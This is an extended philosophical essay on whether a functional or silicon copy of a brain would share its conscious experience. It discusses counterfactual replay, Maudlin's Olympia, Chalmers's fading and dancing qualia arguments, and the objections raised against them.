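The model has five identical neurons, labelled *a* to *e*, in a ring. Each receives signals from the three before it, so *d* receives them from *a*, *b* and *c*. Two input nodes represent the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. One excites *a* and the other excites *b*. Green light activates both nodes, and *a* and *b* together set off the whole ring. Red light makes only *b* fire and blue light makes only *a* fire, because one active neuron is too few to set off the rest. Each connection between the five neurons drops to half its strength after an impulse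 and then recovers over about a second, which stops the ring from running out of control.

The researchers use a simulation of five neurons to represent whatever computation a functionalist thinks is enough for the experience of seeing green. Nobody claims that five simulated neurons are enough, and the researchers invite readers to substitute a larger model.

They recorded the voltages of all five neurons under green light and replayed them in two ways. A feedforward replay overwrites the neurons' voltages with the recording, regardless of what they are doing. A feedback replay, like a laboratory voltage clamp, compares each neuron's voltage with the recording from moment to moment and injects current only if the two differ.

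| Light shown | Neurons that fire with the clamp off | Neurons that fire with the feedback clamp on | Current from the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All five | Replaces the missing inputs to *a* and *b* |
| Red | *b* | All five | Replaces the missing input to *a* |
| Green | All five | All five | None |

When the light is green, the clamp has nothing to correct. Signals pass from the input nodes to *a* and *b*, then around the ring, just as they would with the amplifier switched off. The five neurons have the same activity, and each causes others to fire in the same way.

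The clamp changes what would have happened under a different light. With the clamp off, red light would have made only *b* fire. With it on, all five would have fired under red light, any other light, or none, so the network's activity no longer distinguishes green from anything else. The researchers call the clamp a counterfactual eraser because it removes the alternatives to what happened without changing what happened.

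They regard this as a paradox for computational functionalism, and the argument runs as follows.

1. The person experiences green because her brain carries out a certain computation.
2. Carrying out that computation involves being ready to respond in the right way to other inputs, such as red light.
3. The clamp removes those other responses, so it degrades the computation or ends it.
4. The clamp therefore changes or ends the experience, even though everything that happens in the neurons is the same.

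Green glasses would also guarantee that the person's brain always received a green signal. But her visual cortex would still respond normally to a red signal if one reached it, so the glasses don't change the computation. When she is looking at a green lamp, neither putting on the glasses nor switching on the clamp affects what her neurons do. A functionalist still has to say that the clamp changes her experience and the glasses don't.

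The case works only if the second response to green matches the first exactly. Real neurons are noisy, so two responses never match, and a clamp in a living brain would have to keep replacing the new noise with the recorded noise. This limits laboratory experiments, but it doesn't help computational functionalists much. They think a noiseless digital system could be conscious too, and an exact match is easy to arrange in such a system.

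### Why functionalists need counterfactuals

The easiest way to avoid the argument's conclusion would be to reject its second step and say that a computation is just the series of states that actually occurs. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on this definition almost any object carries out almost any computation.

Suppose the computation for seeing green passes through the states s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub>. A rock warming in the sun also passes through physical states, p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>. If we let p<sub>1</sub> stand for s<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> for s<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> for s<sub>3</sub>, the rock has gone through the computation. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that we could do the same with the changing shadow of a falling leaf. If the right computation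 is enough for an experience, the rock and the shadow would both see green and have countless other experiences.

The usual solution is to add counterfactuals. Kanai and Ma, for example, require the states to match for every possible input, not just the ones that arrive. A device that produces 9 for 3 × 3 isn't multiplying unless it would also have produced 56 for 7 × 8. The rock fails this test because its warming includes no response to a red lamp.

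Counterfactuals may not completely solve the problem. Putnam argued that an object can easily satisfy even a full set of them if we can group its physical states however we like. How we label a device's states also affects which computation it carries out. Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts means 1, but OR if 5 volts means 0. This is why Kanai and Ma also require a computation's states to be real causal divisions in the system.

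Functionalists need counterfactuals to keep rocks from being conscious, but an experience seems to depend only on what happens while it lasts. Campero and colleagues report an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by acting on neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. But an anaesthetic changes both what neurons do and what they would do in other circumstances, so we can't tell from its effects which of the two matters.

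### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin presented a version of this problem, without neurons or a clamp, decades before the simulation. He imagines a clockwork machine called Klara running a program that, according to computational functionalists, produces some experience, such as that of green. Klara is a Turing machine, so it reads and changes symbols on a tape one at a time, following a table of rules. Its tape is a row of water troughs, and the two symbols are a full trough and an empty one.

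Maudlin then looks for the machine that could run the same program on the same starting tape with the least activity. He already knows which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do to each, so he lines them up in the order of its visits. Where Klara returns to a trough, he adds a second one and joins the two with a pipe so that they fill and empty together. A simple arm can now travel along the line, filling and emptying the right troughs, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. It only replays Klara's run, and functionalists will agree that it doesn't see green.

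Next he adds the missing counterfactuals. At each trough he puts a complete copy of Klara, set to the state Klara would have reached by that point. A block of wood jams the copy's gears, and a chain connects the block to a float in the trough. The float stays still if the trough contains what it contained in Klara's run. Otherwise the float moves and the chain pulls out the block, so the arm stops and that copy of Klara takes over. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Given any starting tape, Olympia does what Klara would do, so it runs Klara's program.

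When Olympia runs on the original tape, however, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays jammed. The arm travels along the line exactly as it did without the copies. Maudlin uses this case to show that three claims cannot all be true.

- **Sufficiency:** any system that runs the right program on the right tape has the experience.
- **Necessity:** a system can have the experience only if it is carrying out some non-trivial computation.
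- **Supervenience:** two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, over that period.

Sufficiency implies that Olympia sees green, and necessity implies that the arm alone doesn't. But the physical activity is the same in both, so supervenience implies that their experiences can't differ.

Maudlin also describes smaller changes, since a reader might suspect that so much extra clockwork must alter the physical activity. In one, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy of Klara without touching anything. It would jam the gears if the wooden block came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program. In another, the chains slowly rust until one day they would snap if a float pulled on them. A functionalist has to say that Olympia stops seeing green on that day, although it runs exactly as it did the day before.

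Someone could also argue that a difference in counterfactuals is itself a difference in physical activity. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table. If we remove pins that the ball never goes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them changes how it would have moved if we had launched it another way.

### Replies and what they require of a copy

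A functionalist can accept that experience depends partly on dispositions, meaning how a system would respond to things that don't happen. Kanai and Ma accept this and treat two states as different if they would respond differently to some intervention, even when they behave identically in the actual run. This is less strange than saying that doing nothing can change an experience, because the difference in experience comes with a physical difference. The clamp is attached to the neurons, and the metal is between Olympia's gears, even though neither changes the activity.

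Maudlin agrees that a system's dispositions depend on its whole physical state, but he argues that an object that never touches anything shouldn't be able to affect an experience that is complete when it occurs. He applies the same objection to brains. Suppose researchers record every impulse in a person's brain on two occasions and the recordings match perfectly, but in between she has lost a synapse that played no part in the activity either time. A functionalist who relies on dispositions has to allow that her experience might have changed or even disappeared. The functionalist can reply that losing one synapse removes few dispositions and so probably makes little difference. This reply doesn't work for Olympia, because the pieces of metal disable nearly everything the machine could have done.

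If dispositions matter, a system that reproduces the green-light experience must be able to respond correctly to a red lamp, a blue lamp and a sudden noise, even if none of them ever occurs. It would need counterparts of at least some of the circuits that stay silent in the person's brain while she looks at the green lamp.

Another reply is that the clamp has become part of the system, a conclusion Gidon and colleagues reach themselves in their 2025 paper. They count the clamp among the rules that take the system from one state to the next, even though it seems external to the brain, because showing the participant a red light would reveal that the system's responses have changed. A functionalist can then say that the comparison is between five neurons and a larger system of five neurons plus a clamp, so a difference in experience would not be surprising. The clamp is also active, constantly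 measuring every neuron's voltage and comparing it with the recording.

This is a reasonable answer to the simulation, but it works much less well against Maudlin's pieces of metal, which measure nothing. It also makes the experience depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If we draw it around the neurons alone, the computation and the experience both survive, because the neurons still have all their connections and would respond normally to red if nobody had attached the clamp, much as a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile. A functionalist would need a principled way to choose the boundary, and the same rule would have to apply to the copy. Depending on the rule, a copy could fail to reproduce the experience because of an attached safety device that never had to act.

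Another answer is that actual causation is enough. On this view, the person sees green because her neurons make one another fire in a certain pattern, and it doesn't matter what else they could have done. The clamp that injects no current therefore leaves the experience unchanged, but Zuboff's cartridges end it because they replace the causes. Maudlin favours a view of this kind over computationalism because, on such a view, machinery that plays no part in producing the behaviour doesn't matter. *Conscious Computations* makes a related criticism of Maudlin, that he misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. One could use that distinction to tie experience to the particular run rather than the general procedure.

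The reply needs an account of causation that doesn't rely on counterfactuals. Some philosophers, following David Lewis, explain "*a* made *d* fire" partly by saying that *d* wouldn't have fired without *a*. With the clamp on, *d* would have fired anyway, so on a simple version of that account *a* no longer makes it fire. Gidon and colleagues avoid this result by using a mechanistic account, on which it matters that the signal from *a* actually crosses the synapse and excites *d*.

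Actual causation also has to exclude the rock, and it probably can, because the rock doesn't contain separate parts that set one another off in the same pattern as the neurons. But a huge arrangement of falling dominoes could reproduce that pattern once, without being able to respond to anything else. Someone who thinks actual causation is enough must either accept that the dominoes might see green or add a condition, perhaps about what the parts are made of.

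This reply allows a simpler copy, which would have to reproduce the chain of causes among the parts that were active while the person saw green but wouldn't need to be able to respond to red. Playing a recording into every part separately wouldn't be enough. Stimulating a few neurons and letting the rest respond, as in the experiments on mice, would preserve much more of that chain.

The last option is to give up computation as the basis of experience. Gidon and colleagues lean this way in the 2025 paper. They suggest that experience may depend on what they call natural counterfactuals, which come from the brain's composition, structure and dynamics. A brain and a computer might carry out the same computation under normal conditions but respond very differently to a change in temperature, pressure or acidity. They think removing these counterfactuals would require physically changing the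 brain.

It isn't clear that this avoids the paradox. If it is odd for the experience of green to depend on how the brain would have responded to a red light that never came on, it is at least as odd for the experience to depend on how the tissue would have responded to a fever that never occurred. To avoid the problem, a non-computational theory would have to make experience depend on something physically going on at the time, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. A copy would then have to reproduce that process as well as the pattern of firing. It wouldn't necessarily need living cells, though, since Maudlin's argument leaves open whether a brain made of silicon, or even of water pipes, could be conscious.

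## Would a copy with the same functional organisation have the same experience?

A replay reproduces the firing in a person's brain but removes the connections that normally cause it. A silicon brain might keep those connections. Suppose engineers build one chip for each neuron and link the chips so that each responds to its neighbours exactly as the original neuron would. When the lamp turns green, the chips activate one another in the same pattern as the neurons would, and they would also have matched the neurons' response if the lamp had turned red. Chalmers argues that such a brain would have the same experience of green as the original.

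David Chalmers defends a principle of organizational invariance: if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. In symbols, if x is conscious and F(x) = F(y), then E(x) = E(y), where F(x) is the fine-grained functional organisation of x, including its state at the time, and E(x) is the qualitative character of its experience.

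The principle is that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experience. That organisation must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and the principle covers only what could happen under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers allows that a silicon brain with no experience may be logically possible, but this doesn't count against the principle, just as the logical possibility of a universe without relativity doesn't count against Einstein's theory.

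The principle is also conditional, so it could still be true even if no chip could do a neuron's job and nobody could therefore build a silicon brain with the right organisation.

### Block's nation of China

Ned Block proposed his population of China thought experiment as a counterexample to views of this kind. Each citizen does the work of a neuron, receiving radio signals from some people and sending signals to others, and together they control a robot body. When the robot faces a green lamp, the citizens exchange the same signals that neurons would, and the robot presses the button. According to the principle, the population as a whole then sees green, even if no individual citizen does. John Searle made a similar point with water pipes and wind machines.

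Most people find it very hard to believe that a population could be conscious, but Chalmers's comparison with a mass of neurons is one reason not to rely on that reaction. Someone small enough to walk around inside the person's brain wouldn't find anything green there either. The reaction may also come from features that have little to do with the population's organisation. The population is enormous, very slow and spread over a continent, and its members have minds of their own. Nobody can picture billions of people exchanging signals in the right pattern, so most of us probably picture a crowd with radios and ask whether it is conscious.

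That weakens the counterexample but gives no reason to accept the principle. Chalmers describes the result as a stand-off between intuitions and offers two thought experiments to resolve it.

### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers starts by supposing that the principle is false, and that a silicon copy of the person, which he calls Robot, has no experience. He then imagines surgeons gradually turning the person's brain into Robot's. They replace one neuron with a chip that picks up the same electrical and chemical signals, computes the neuron's response and sends out the same signals the neuron would have sent. When they replace the neuron next to it, they can link the two chips directly. If other brain cells, such as glia, turn out to matter, they replace those as well. They continue until no biological parts are left.

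1. Every system in the series has the same fine-grained functional organisation, so they all behave alike and make the same judgements about their experiences.
2. If the person sees green and Robot experiences nothing, the experience must either disappear at a single replacement or fade over many.
3. It doesn't disappear at a single replacement.
4. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but badly wrong about its own experience.
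5. Conscious, rational beings whose minds are working normally are not that badly wrong about their experiences.
6. So Robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers supports the third premise by asking what a sudden disappearance would involve. The surgeons could swap one neuron and its chip back and forth, and the person's whole visual field would blink on and off. They could narrow the cause down to a few molecules. In every known fundamental law, one quantity varies continuously with another, so a sudden disappearance would be an exception. Some physical systems do change dramatically after a tiny disturbance, but they pass through intermediate values on the way, so experience in a brain that changed like this would fade rapidly rather than disappear suddenly.

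The fourth premise concerns a system halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe. If experience has partly faded, the green lamp might look a washed-out grey to Joe, and emerald and lime might look the same. But Joe still says that the lamp is a vivid green and that emerald is darker than lime. If belief depends only on how the brain functions, he believes it too. Joe keeps all his abilities, unlike people falling asleep, whose abilities fade along with their experience and who don't usually go on thinking that they are wide awake.

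Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might know the truth and be unable to say it. He imagined a patient who wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind" but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the view, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips produce the new belief. A belief that appeared without any change in how the brain works would be independent of the brain.

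People often give a weaker version of the argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which defends a non-physicalist view of the mind, presents it as an induction in which replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so consciousness stays the same, and repeating the step leads to a conscious silicon brain. By the same reasoning, a single grain of sand is a heap, because taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers instead allows that each replacement might fade the experience slightly, and he rejects this possibility because of the mistakes Joe would have to make.

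The same series could lead from a brain to Block's population. Surgeons could replace each neuron with a tiny person, or with a full-sized one connected by radio. China has about 1.4 billion people and a brain has up to a hundred billion neurons, so each citizen would have to do the work of up to about 70 neurons. Chalmers therefore lets each worker handle several neurons and keep written records of their states. One person with a vast pile of paper could even do the work of all the neurons, and Chalmers accepts that this system would be conscious if it preserved the brain's causal organisation. Some readers will take that as a reason to look for a mistake in the argument.

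### The dancing qualia argument

Even if the fading qualia argument works, a silicon copy might see red when a lamp turns green. The copy would be conscious, but the engineers wouldn't have reproduced the original experience. The argument can't exclude this, because the intermediate systems, part neuron and part silicon, needn't be badly wrong about anything. The colours they see could shift gradually and stay just as vivid, and the systems could still tell emerald from lime.

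Chalmers's second argument therefore matters more for copying a particular experience. Suppose the silicon copy sees red where the person sees green.

1. Line up eleven brains that are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% silicon. Green and red differ so much that at least two neighbours in the line must have noticeably different experiences, such as green and yellow.
2. These two brains differ in at most a tenth of their parts. Surgeons can install the silicon version of that tenth next to the neurons that do the same job, with a switch that determines which of them the rest of the brain uses.
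3. Flipping the switch turns one brain into the other, so the lamp changes from green to yellow before the person's eyes.
4. Both circuits do the same job, so the person's functional organisation doesn't change. She doesn't remark on the lamp or judge that anything has happened, even if the surgeons flip the switch back and forth all afternoon.
5. But a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in her experience.
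6. So the experience doesn't change, and the two brains don't differ in the way the argument supposed.

Chalmers keeps the replaced part small because swapping half the brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a difference. He also warns about a consequence of rejecting the fifth premise. Molecules in the brain change constantly while the cells keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details and people couldn't notice large changes, everyone's experience of colour might be changing all the time without their noticing.

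The argument doesn't exclude very small differences. Ten unnoticeable steps could separate one green from a slightly bluer one. Chalmers answers that colour experience probably depends on a small area of the visual cortex, so the switch could replace all of it at once and the person ought to notice even a slight shift. But some shifts would still be too small for her to notice, and Farkas's colour patches suggest that two experiences can differ by that little. So the argument supports, at most, a match that the person couldn't tell from the original. Chalmers also makes the separate, reasonable point that it would be strangely arbitrary if nature allowed tiny inversions but no large ones.

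He also leaves open the case of copies that run much faster or slower than a brain, since nobody could switch one of their circuits into it directly. The surgeons would first have to slow the copy down or speed it up, and that change of speed might itself change the experience. Block's population is one such copy, because its members would take far longer than neurons to pass on a signal.

The dancing argument also works against absent experience, because the switch could make the green flicker between vivid and faint without the person noticing. In 1995, Chalmers considered it the more powerful of the two arguments. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now thinks the fading argument is stronger. If Chalmers is right, there is a better case that a silicon copy would have some experience than that it would have the experience of green.

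### Could experience end without vanishing or fading?

Mogensen argues that the fading argument leaves out a possibility. Suppose sculptors gradually replace the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, keeping its shape. At some stage, it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that a bronze statue stands there. Nobody can identify which replacement ended the bronze statue, but at no stage has it become a bronze of someone else.

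Experience could end in the same way if seeing green is a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue. The pattern stays the same throughout the surgery, but after enough replacements, it becomes indeterminate whether it still counts as brain activity, and so whether Joe still sees vivid green. He certainly isn't seeing a washed-out grey, because his brain never switches to a different pattern.

On this view, no one can truly say that any particular replacement ended the experience. Joe also isn't definitely having one experience while believing that he has another. He may wrongly insist that he is definitely conscious, but Robot does too, and anyone who denies the principle has already accepted that an unconscious system could do this.

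The proposal requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe in. Mogensen replies that animals evolved from single cells by small steps, and it would be incredible if a single one of those steps had taken life from no experience to experience. He also thinks that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is vague, so anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity should expect consciousness to be vague too.

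The view that only neurons can produce experience faces a harder problem if the surgeons work in a different order, replacing the neurons that handle vision and leaving the rest alone. On that view, Joe should now hear and feel normally but see nothing. He would definitely be conscious, yet he would say that the lamp looked green and definitely be wrong.

To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that conscious brain activity is holistic: activity in the neurons for hearing is conscious only as part of a pattern that unites activity across the brain. On this view, whether Joe hears anything depends on whether the whole mixture of neurons and chips counts as having brain activity. If that is indeterminate, so is whether he has any experience at all. People who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex are different because the overall pattern lacks visual information, whereas Joe's chips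 still supply the information.

Holism is the least secure part of this reply. In an earlier, 2024 version of the paper, Mogensen wrote that he felt confident about vagueness but went back and forth on whether holism was believable. Still, rejecting holism doesn't clearly rescue the fading argument. Mogensen notes that Chalmers himself accepts a form of it, with some caveats. A prominent alternative to holism is Victor Lamme's theory that activity within the visual areas can be enough for visual experience. But if experience can arise there without reaching the processes people use to report it, a normal person could be wrong about what she is experiencing, which puts the argument's fifth premise in doubt.

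Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, a single replacement would end both Joe's brain activity and his experience. Mogensen tries to make this seem less strange by imagining that he repeatedly writes a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time. The pencil marks fade, but the socks in the sentence stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience could degrade while the lamp kept looking vividly green until the experience ended.

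The comparison works if vividness is a property of what an experience represents, as brightness is a property of the socks. Someone who thinks vividness is a feature of the experience itself will expect it to weaken along with the experience's physical basis. Appealing to vagueness is also a weaker reply to the dancing argument. A philosopher who thinks silicon produces a different colour experience has to accept a definite change somewhere in the series, and still has to explain why the person wouldn't notice it.

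### Would the person notice a change?

Both arguments depend on the person being a good judge of her own experience. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) argues that the people they are meant to convince have no reason to grant this, because they already doubt Robot, which has no neurons, when it says that it sees green. Joe, who has a few million neurons, says the same thing for much the same reasons, so it would be odd for them to trust him.

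Schwitzgebel illustrates the problem with a deliberately simple model of introspection. Part of the brain, the introspection module, finds out what the person is experiencing by sending signals to other areas and interpreting the replies. Suppose surgeons replace the colour area with chips that send back exactly what the neurons would have sent. The module concludes that the person is seeing green, whether or not the chips produce any experience. Real introspection is surely messier, but any process that depends on signals from the replaced area will have the same problem.

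Schwitzgebel (2024), in a second post with the same title, applies this to the dancing argument. A person with good eyesight can normally tell a green tree from a red one. If a device between her and a red tree turned all the red light green, she would judge the tree to be green, and nobody would think this showed anything strange about her eyesight. The silicon circuit is like the device. If it produced an experience of yellow but sent on the signals for green, we would expect her to make the wrong judgement.

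Chalmers could answer that nothing has gone wrong with Joe. In his original paper, he considers people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. He says their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe draws sensible conclusions and shows no sign of confusion. He claims only that rational beings with unimpaired minds can't be so badly mistaken. According to Mogensen, Block replies that Joe's introspection is impaired in the ordinary sense, since it gives him wildly false answers. Saying it must be healthy because it functions like the person's assumes that functional organisation is all that matters, which is the point in dispute.

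Healthy people also make mistakes about their experience. In experiments on change blindness, they fail to notice large changes in a scene, usually when their attention is elsewhere or something briefly interrupts their view. People disagree about whether they feel their shoes all the time or only when they think about them, and some of them are probably wrong. Mogensen cites evidence that experience might come in separate frames, with brief, regular gaps in consciousness between them. If it does, nobody notices the gaps because nobody is conscious during them. That makes it less bizarre that a visual field could blink on and off unnoticed, though the person in the dancing argument is conscious the whole time.

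None of these mistakes is as bad as Joe's. A person who misses a change in a photograph can usually see it once someone points it out, but Joe could study the lamp all day without finding his error. Schwitzgebel quotes Block as agreeing that familiar cases offer no precedent for such massive unreliability. But nobody has ever had half their brain replaced by chips designed to send the normal signals, so the lack of precedent isn't very informative. The argument still shows that anyone who denies the principle has to accept that a calm, intelligent and conscious person could be permanently wrong about the colour in front of her.

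Schwitzgebel still thinks a functional copy of a person could well be conscious, but for a different reason. He argues that the universe probably contains many intelligent species with very different biology, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness.

Recent supporters of the replacement arguments haven't removed the difficulty. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) considers replacing one region of the brain so that some qualia disappear while the brain keeps working normally. It argues that this seems contradictory, because people know whether they based a decision on a conscious experience or a gut feeling. For example, a person who presses a button because a lamp looks green knows that this is her reason. But after the surgery she would give that explanation whether or not it was true, so the argument still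 relies on trusting her introspection.

Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, add evidence from sensory implants and motor prostheses, which already connect artificial parts to the nervous system with no sign that they disrupt experience. These devices show that a brain can stay conscious while working with electronics, but they differ greatly from Chalmers's chips. A cochlear implant leaves the cortex in place and doesn't do the same job as the part of the ear it bypasses, and many users notice that speech sounds different. Every side in this dispute predicts that if surgeons replaced part of the cortex with an exact functional substitute, the patient would report no change.

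### A change of experience and an experience of change

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, object to the dancing argument on different grounds. They accept that it would be very implausible for a person to experience a change of colour and not report it. They deny that anyone in the story experiences a change.

They describe a man called Bob with two visual cortices, one of neurons and one of silicon, and a switch between them. CarboBob is Bob's body and the rest of his brain connected to the neurons, and SiliBob is the same body and brain connected to the silicon. Suppose the lamp looks green to CarboBob and red to SiliBob. When the surgeons flip the switch, an experience of green gives way to an experience of red, but it doesn't follow that CarboBob or SiliBob experiences a change. Similarly, if one person leaves a room and another enters, the two may see the lamp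 differently without either seeing it change.

Chalmers could reply that replacing a small part of a brain doesn't turn someone into a different person, which is why he limited the replacement to a tenth. van Heuveln and colleagues argue from memory instead, because philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person. To notice a change, Bob has to compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago. They think that remembering a colour uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it. SiliBob would therefore remember the lamp through the silicon cortex, and the remembered lamp would look red too, so as far as he could tell, it had always looked red.

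This explains how a large change could pass unnoticed without any fault in Bob's reasoning. The explanation works only if the replaced circuit helps him remember colours as well as see them. If other neurons stored the remembered colour, SiliBob would remember green and see red, yet judge them to be the same. Van Heuveln and colleagues reject that possibility because they think experiences arise from physical states and can't be stored as experiences.

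The explanation doesn't help if two colours are present at once. Suppose the surgeons replace only the circuits for the left half of the person's visual field, and she looks between two identical green lamps. If silicon produces red, the left lamp looks red and the right one looks green, yet she compares them carefully and says that they match. She doesn't have to remember anything, and no switch has changed her from one system into another. An opponent of the principle would have to rely on Schwitzgebel's point that the chips send the signals for green to the rest of the brain. That answer is possible, but it means accepting that a person can see two very different colours side by side and be unable to tell them apart.

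### Sufficient, but not necessary

Chalmers argues that the two thought experiments make the principle plausible, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. If they succeed, then under the actual laws of nature, two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation would have the same type of experience, apart perhaps from differences too small to notice. A silicon copy in the right state would see the lamp as the person does. An experience could still be more than a functional organisation. Chalmers calls his view nonreductive functionalism because it allows that experience might be something over and above the physical world, even though the laws of nature tie it to certain kinds of organisation.

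The arguments don't show that the same organisation is necessary for having the same experience. The person's brain changes between Monday and Tuesday, as some connections strengthen and others disappear, yet the lamp may look exactly the same on both days. Matching her full organisation would also mean copying her memories of school and her ability to ride a bicycle, and another brain seems unlikely to need those to see her shade of green. Chalmers allows that matching the organisation at a coarser level than neurons might be enough.

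The same distinction affects what the principle implies about the clamp that injects no current. If the clamp counts as part of the system, switching it on changes the system's functional organisation, because the neurons would no longer respond normally to red. The principle guarantees the same experience only when the organisation is the same, so a person could accept it and still think that the clamp leaves the experience of green unchanged.

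## How much physical detail would the copy have to keep?

In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace each neuron with a chip that does the same job. Whether anyone could make such a chip depends on what that job includes. A simple circuit could fire whenever it received enough signals from its neighbours. But a real neuron also releases chemicals, produces electric currents and keeps itself alive, and some of these activities change what other neurons do.

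Choosing the grain, or level of detail, therefore involves a trade-off. Many materials might match a brain's organisation at a coarse grain, but a coarse match may leave out something the experience of green depends on. Matching every molecular interaction would leave out much less, but perhaps only brain tissue could do it.

### What a neuron does besides firing

Timing is the simplest example. Two signals that reach a neuron together can make it fire when the same signals a few milliseconds apart would not. Chips that sent all the right signals in the right order, but at the wrong times, could therefore produce different activity. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) points out in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that functionalists tend to ignore how long a process takes, much as people say that the same word processor runs on a fast computer and a slow one.

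Parts of a neuron can also act on their own. A neuron receives most of its signals on branches called dendrites, and a dendrite can produce a small local spike that releases a chemical nearby but rarely affects the cell body. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) therefore suggests in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the unit to copy may sometimes be a dendrite or a group of dendrites. A chip that reproduced only the neuron's main impulses would miss these local effects.

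Some chemicals spread outside the connections between neurons. Nitric oxide passes freely through cell membranes, so a neuron that releases it can affect nearby cells whether or not a synapse joins them. Seth, who takes the example from Cao, thinks a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas of the brain. To reproduce these effects, engineers would need to know where the cells are as well as how they are connected.

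Neurons may fire for reasons unrelated to signalling. Seth describes work by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) in which some impulses protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such compounds to remove, so to match these impulses it would have to model part of the neuron's metabolism and calculate when the neuron would have needed to fire.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that large-scale electrical rhythms matter most. Doctors record these brain waves from the scalp, and they come partly from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire. He describes an experiment in which Grabowska and colleagues (2020) showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at its own rate. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and their brain activity mostly matched its flicker. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit so that the flies would associate the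 small object with reward. Afterwards, the flies were more likely to attend to the small object, and a faster rhythm in their brains, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, synchronised with its flicker.

The experiment links the rhythm with attention, but the rhythm could be a by-product of the activity that matters. Block has also asked Godfrey-Smith why flickering electric lights, which might disturb such rhythms, don't have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it. If he is right about the rhythms, a copy would need similar diffuse electrical activity, and a computer program that only calculated the rhythms would not have it.

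### Could another material do the same job?

Philosophers often illustrate functionalism with objects that have a single, simple purpose and are easy to make from many materials. Cao argues that brains are different because evolution has given their parts many jobs at once. The same molecules may carry signals, supply energy and control growth. A substitute that did one of these jobs perfectly might fail at the others, so each additional job reduces the number of suitable materials. She adds that although the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

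Seth mentions a similar case in silicon. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the designs relied on how far their components were from the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. An engineer who copied the circuit diagram onto another chip could have lost the function, because the diagram left out details the design depended on.

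One way around the problem would be to simulate the molecules. Cao replies that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing. Simulating a whole brain this way might be impossible for any computer in the time and space available. This argument applies only if the copy has to include individual proteins, which is the point in dispute. The simulation could also run slowly, although a slow copy might not have the same experience.

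Godfrey-Smith makes a more basic objection. He thinks no system made of a different material could be a perfect functional duplicate of a brain, because functional similarity comes in degrees. If one process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy works slightly differently. His *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* argues that the differences between a living brain and a computer would be much larger than this. Neurons change whenever they are active, so they don't respond to the same stimulus twice in exactly the same way. Engineers design computers to avoid such changes unless a program calls for them.

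He uses this to resist the fading and dancing qualia arguments, in which a person's brain keeps working the same way while surgeons replace its neurons with chips. If each chip works slightly differently from the neuron it replaces, the differences will accumulate, and the person's behaviour will gradually change too. We then don't have to conclude that her experience stays the same.

How much this helps depends on the size of the differences. Suppose that after the surgery the person presses the button two milliseconds later and still calmly describes a vivid green. If she actually sees grey, her mistake is almost as puzzling as if her timing had not changed. Small functional differences therefore do little to weaken Chalmers's arguments. Large ones would weaken them more, but then the surgeons have failed to make good replacements.

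Cao's conclusion also leaves some room for copying a single experience. She doubts that another material could reproduce everything a typical brain does, but she is agnostic, or even optimistic, about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer functions matter for them. Seeing one shade of green for a second presumably requires less than a whole mental life, though nobody knows how much less.

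### Block on roles and realisers

Cao claims that other materials probably couldn't have the same organisation as a brain. She takes no position on whether systems with the same organisation have the same experience. Ned Block argues that the experience could change even if chips did everything the neurons did. In an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block mentions the difficulty of copying diffusing chemicals but sets it aside.

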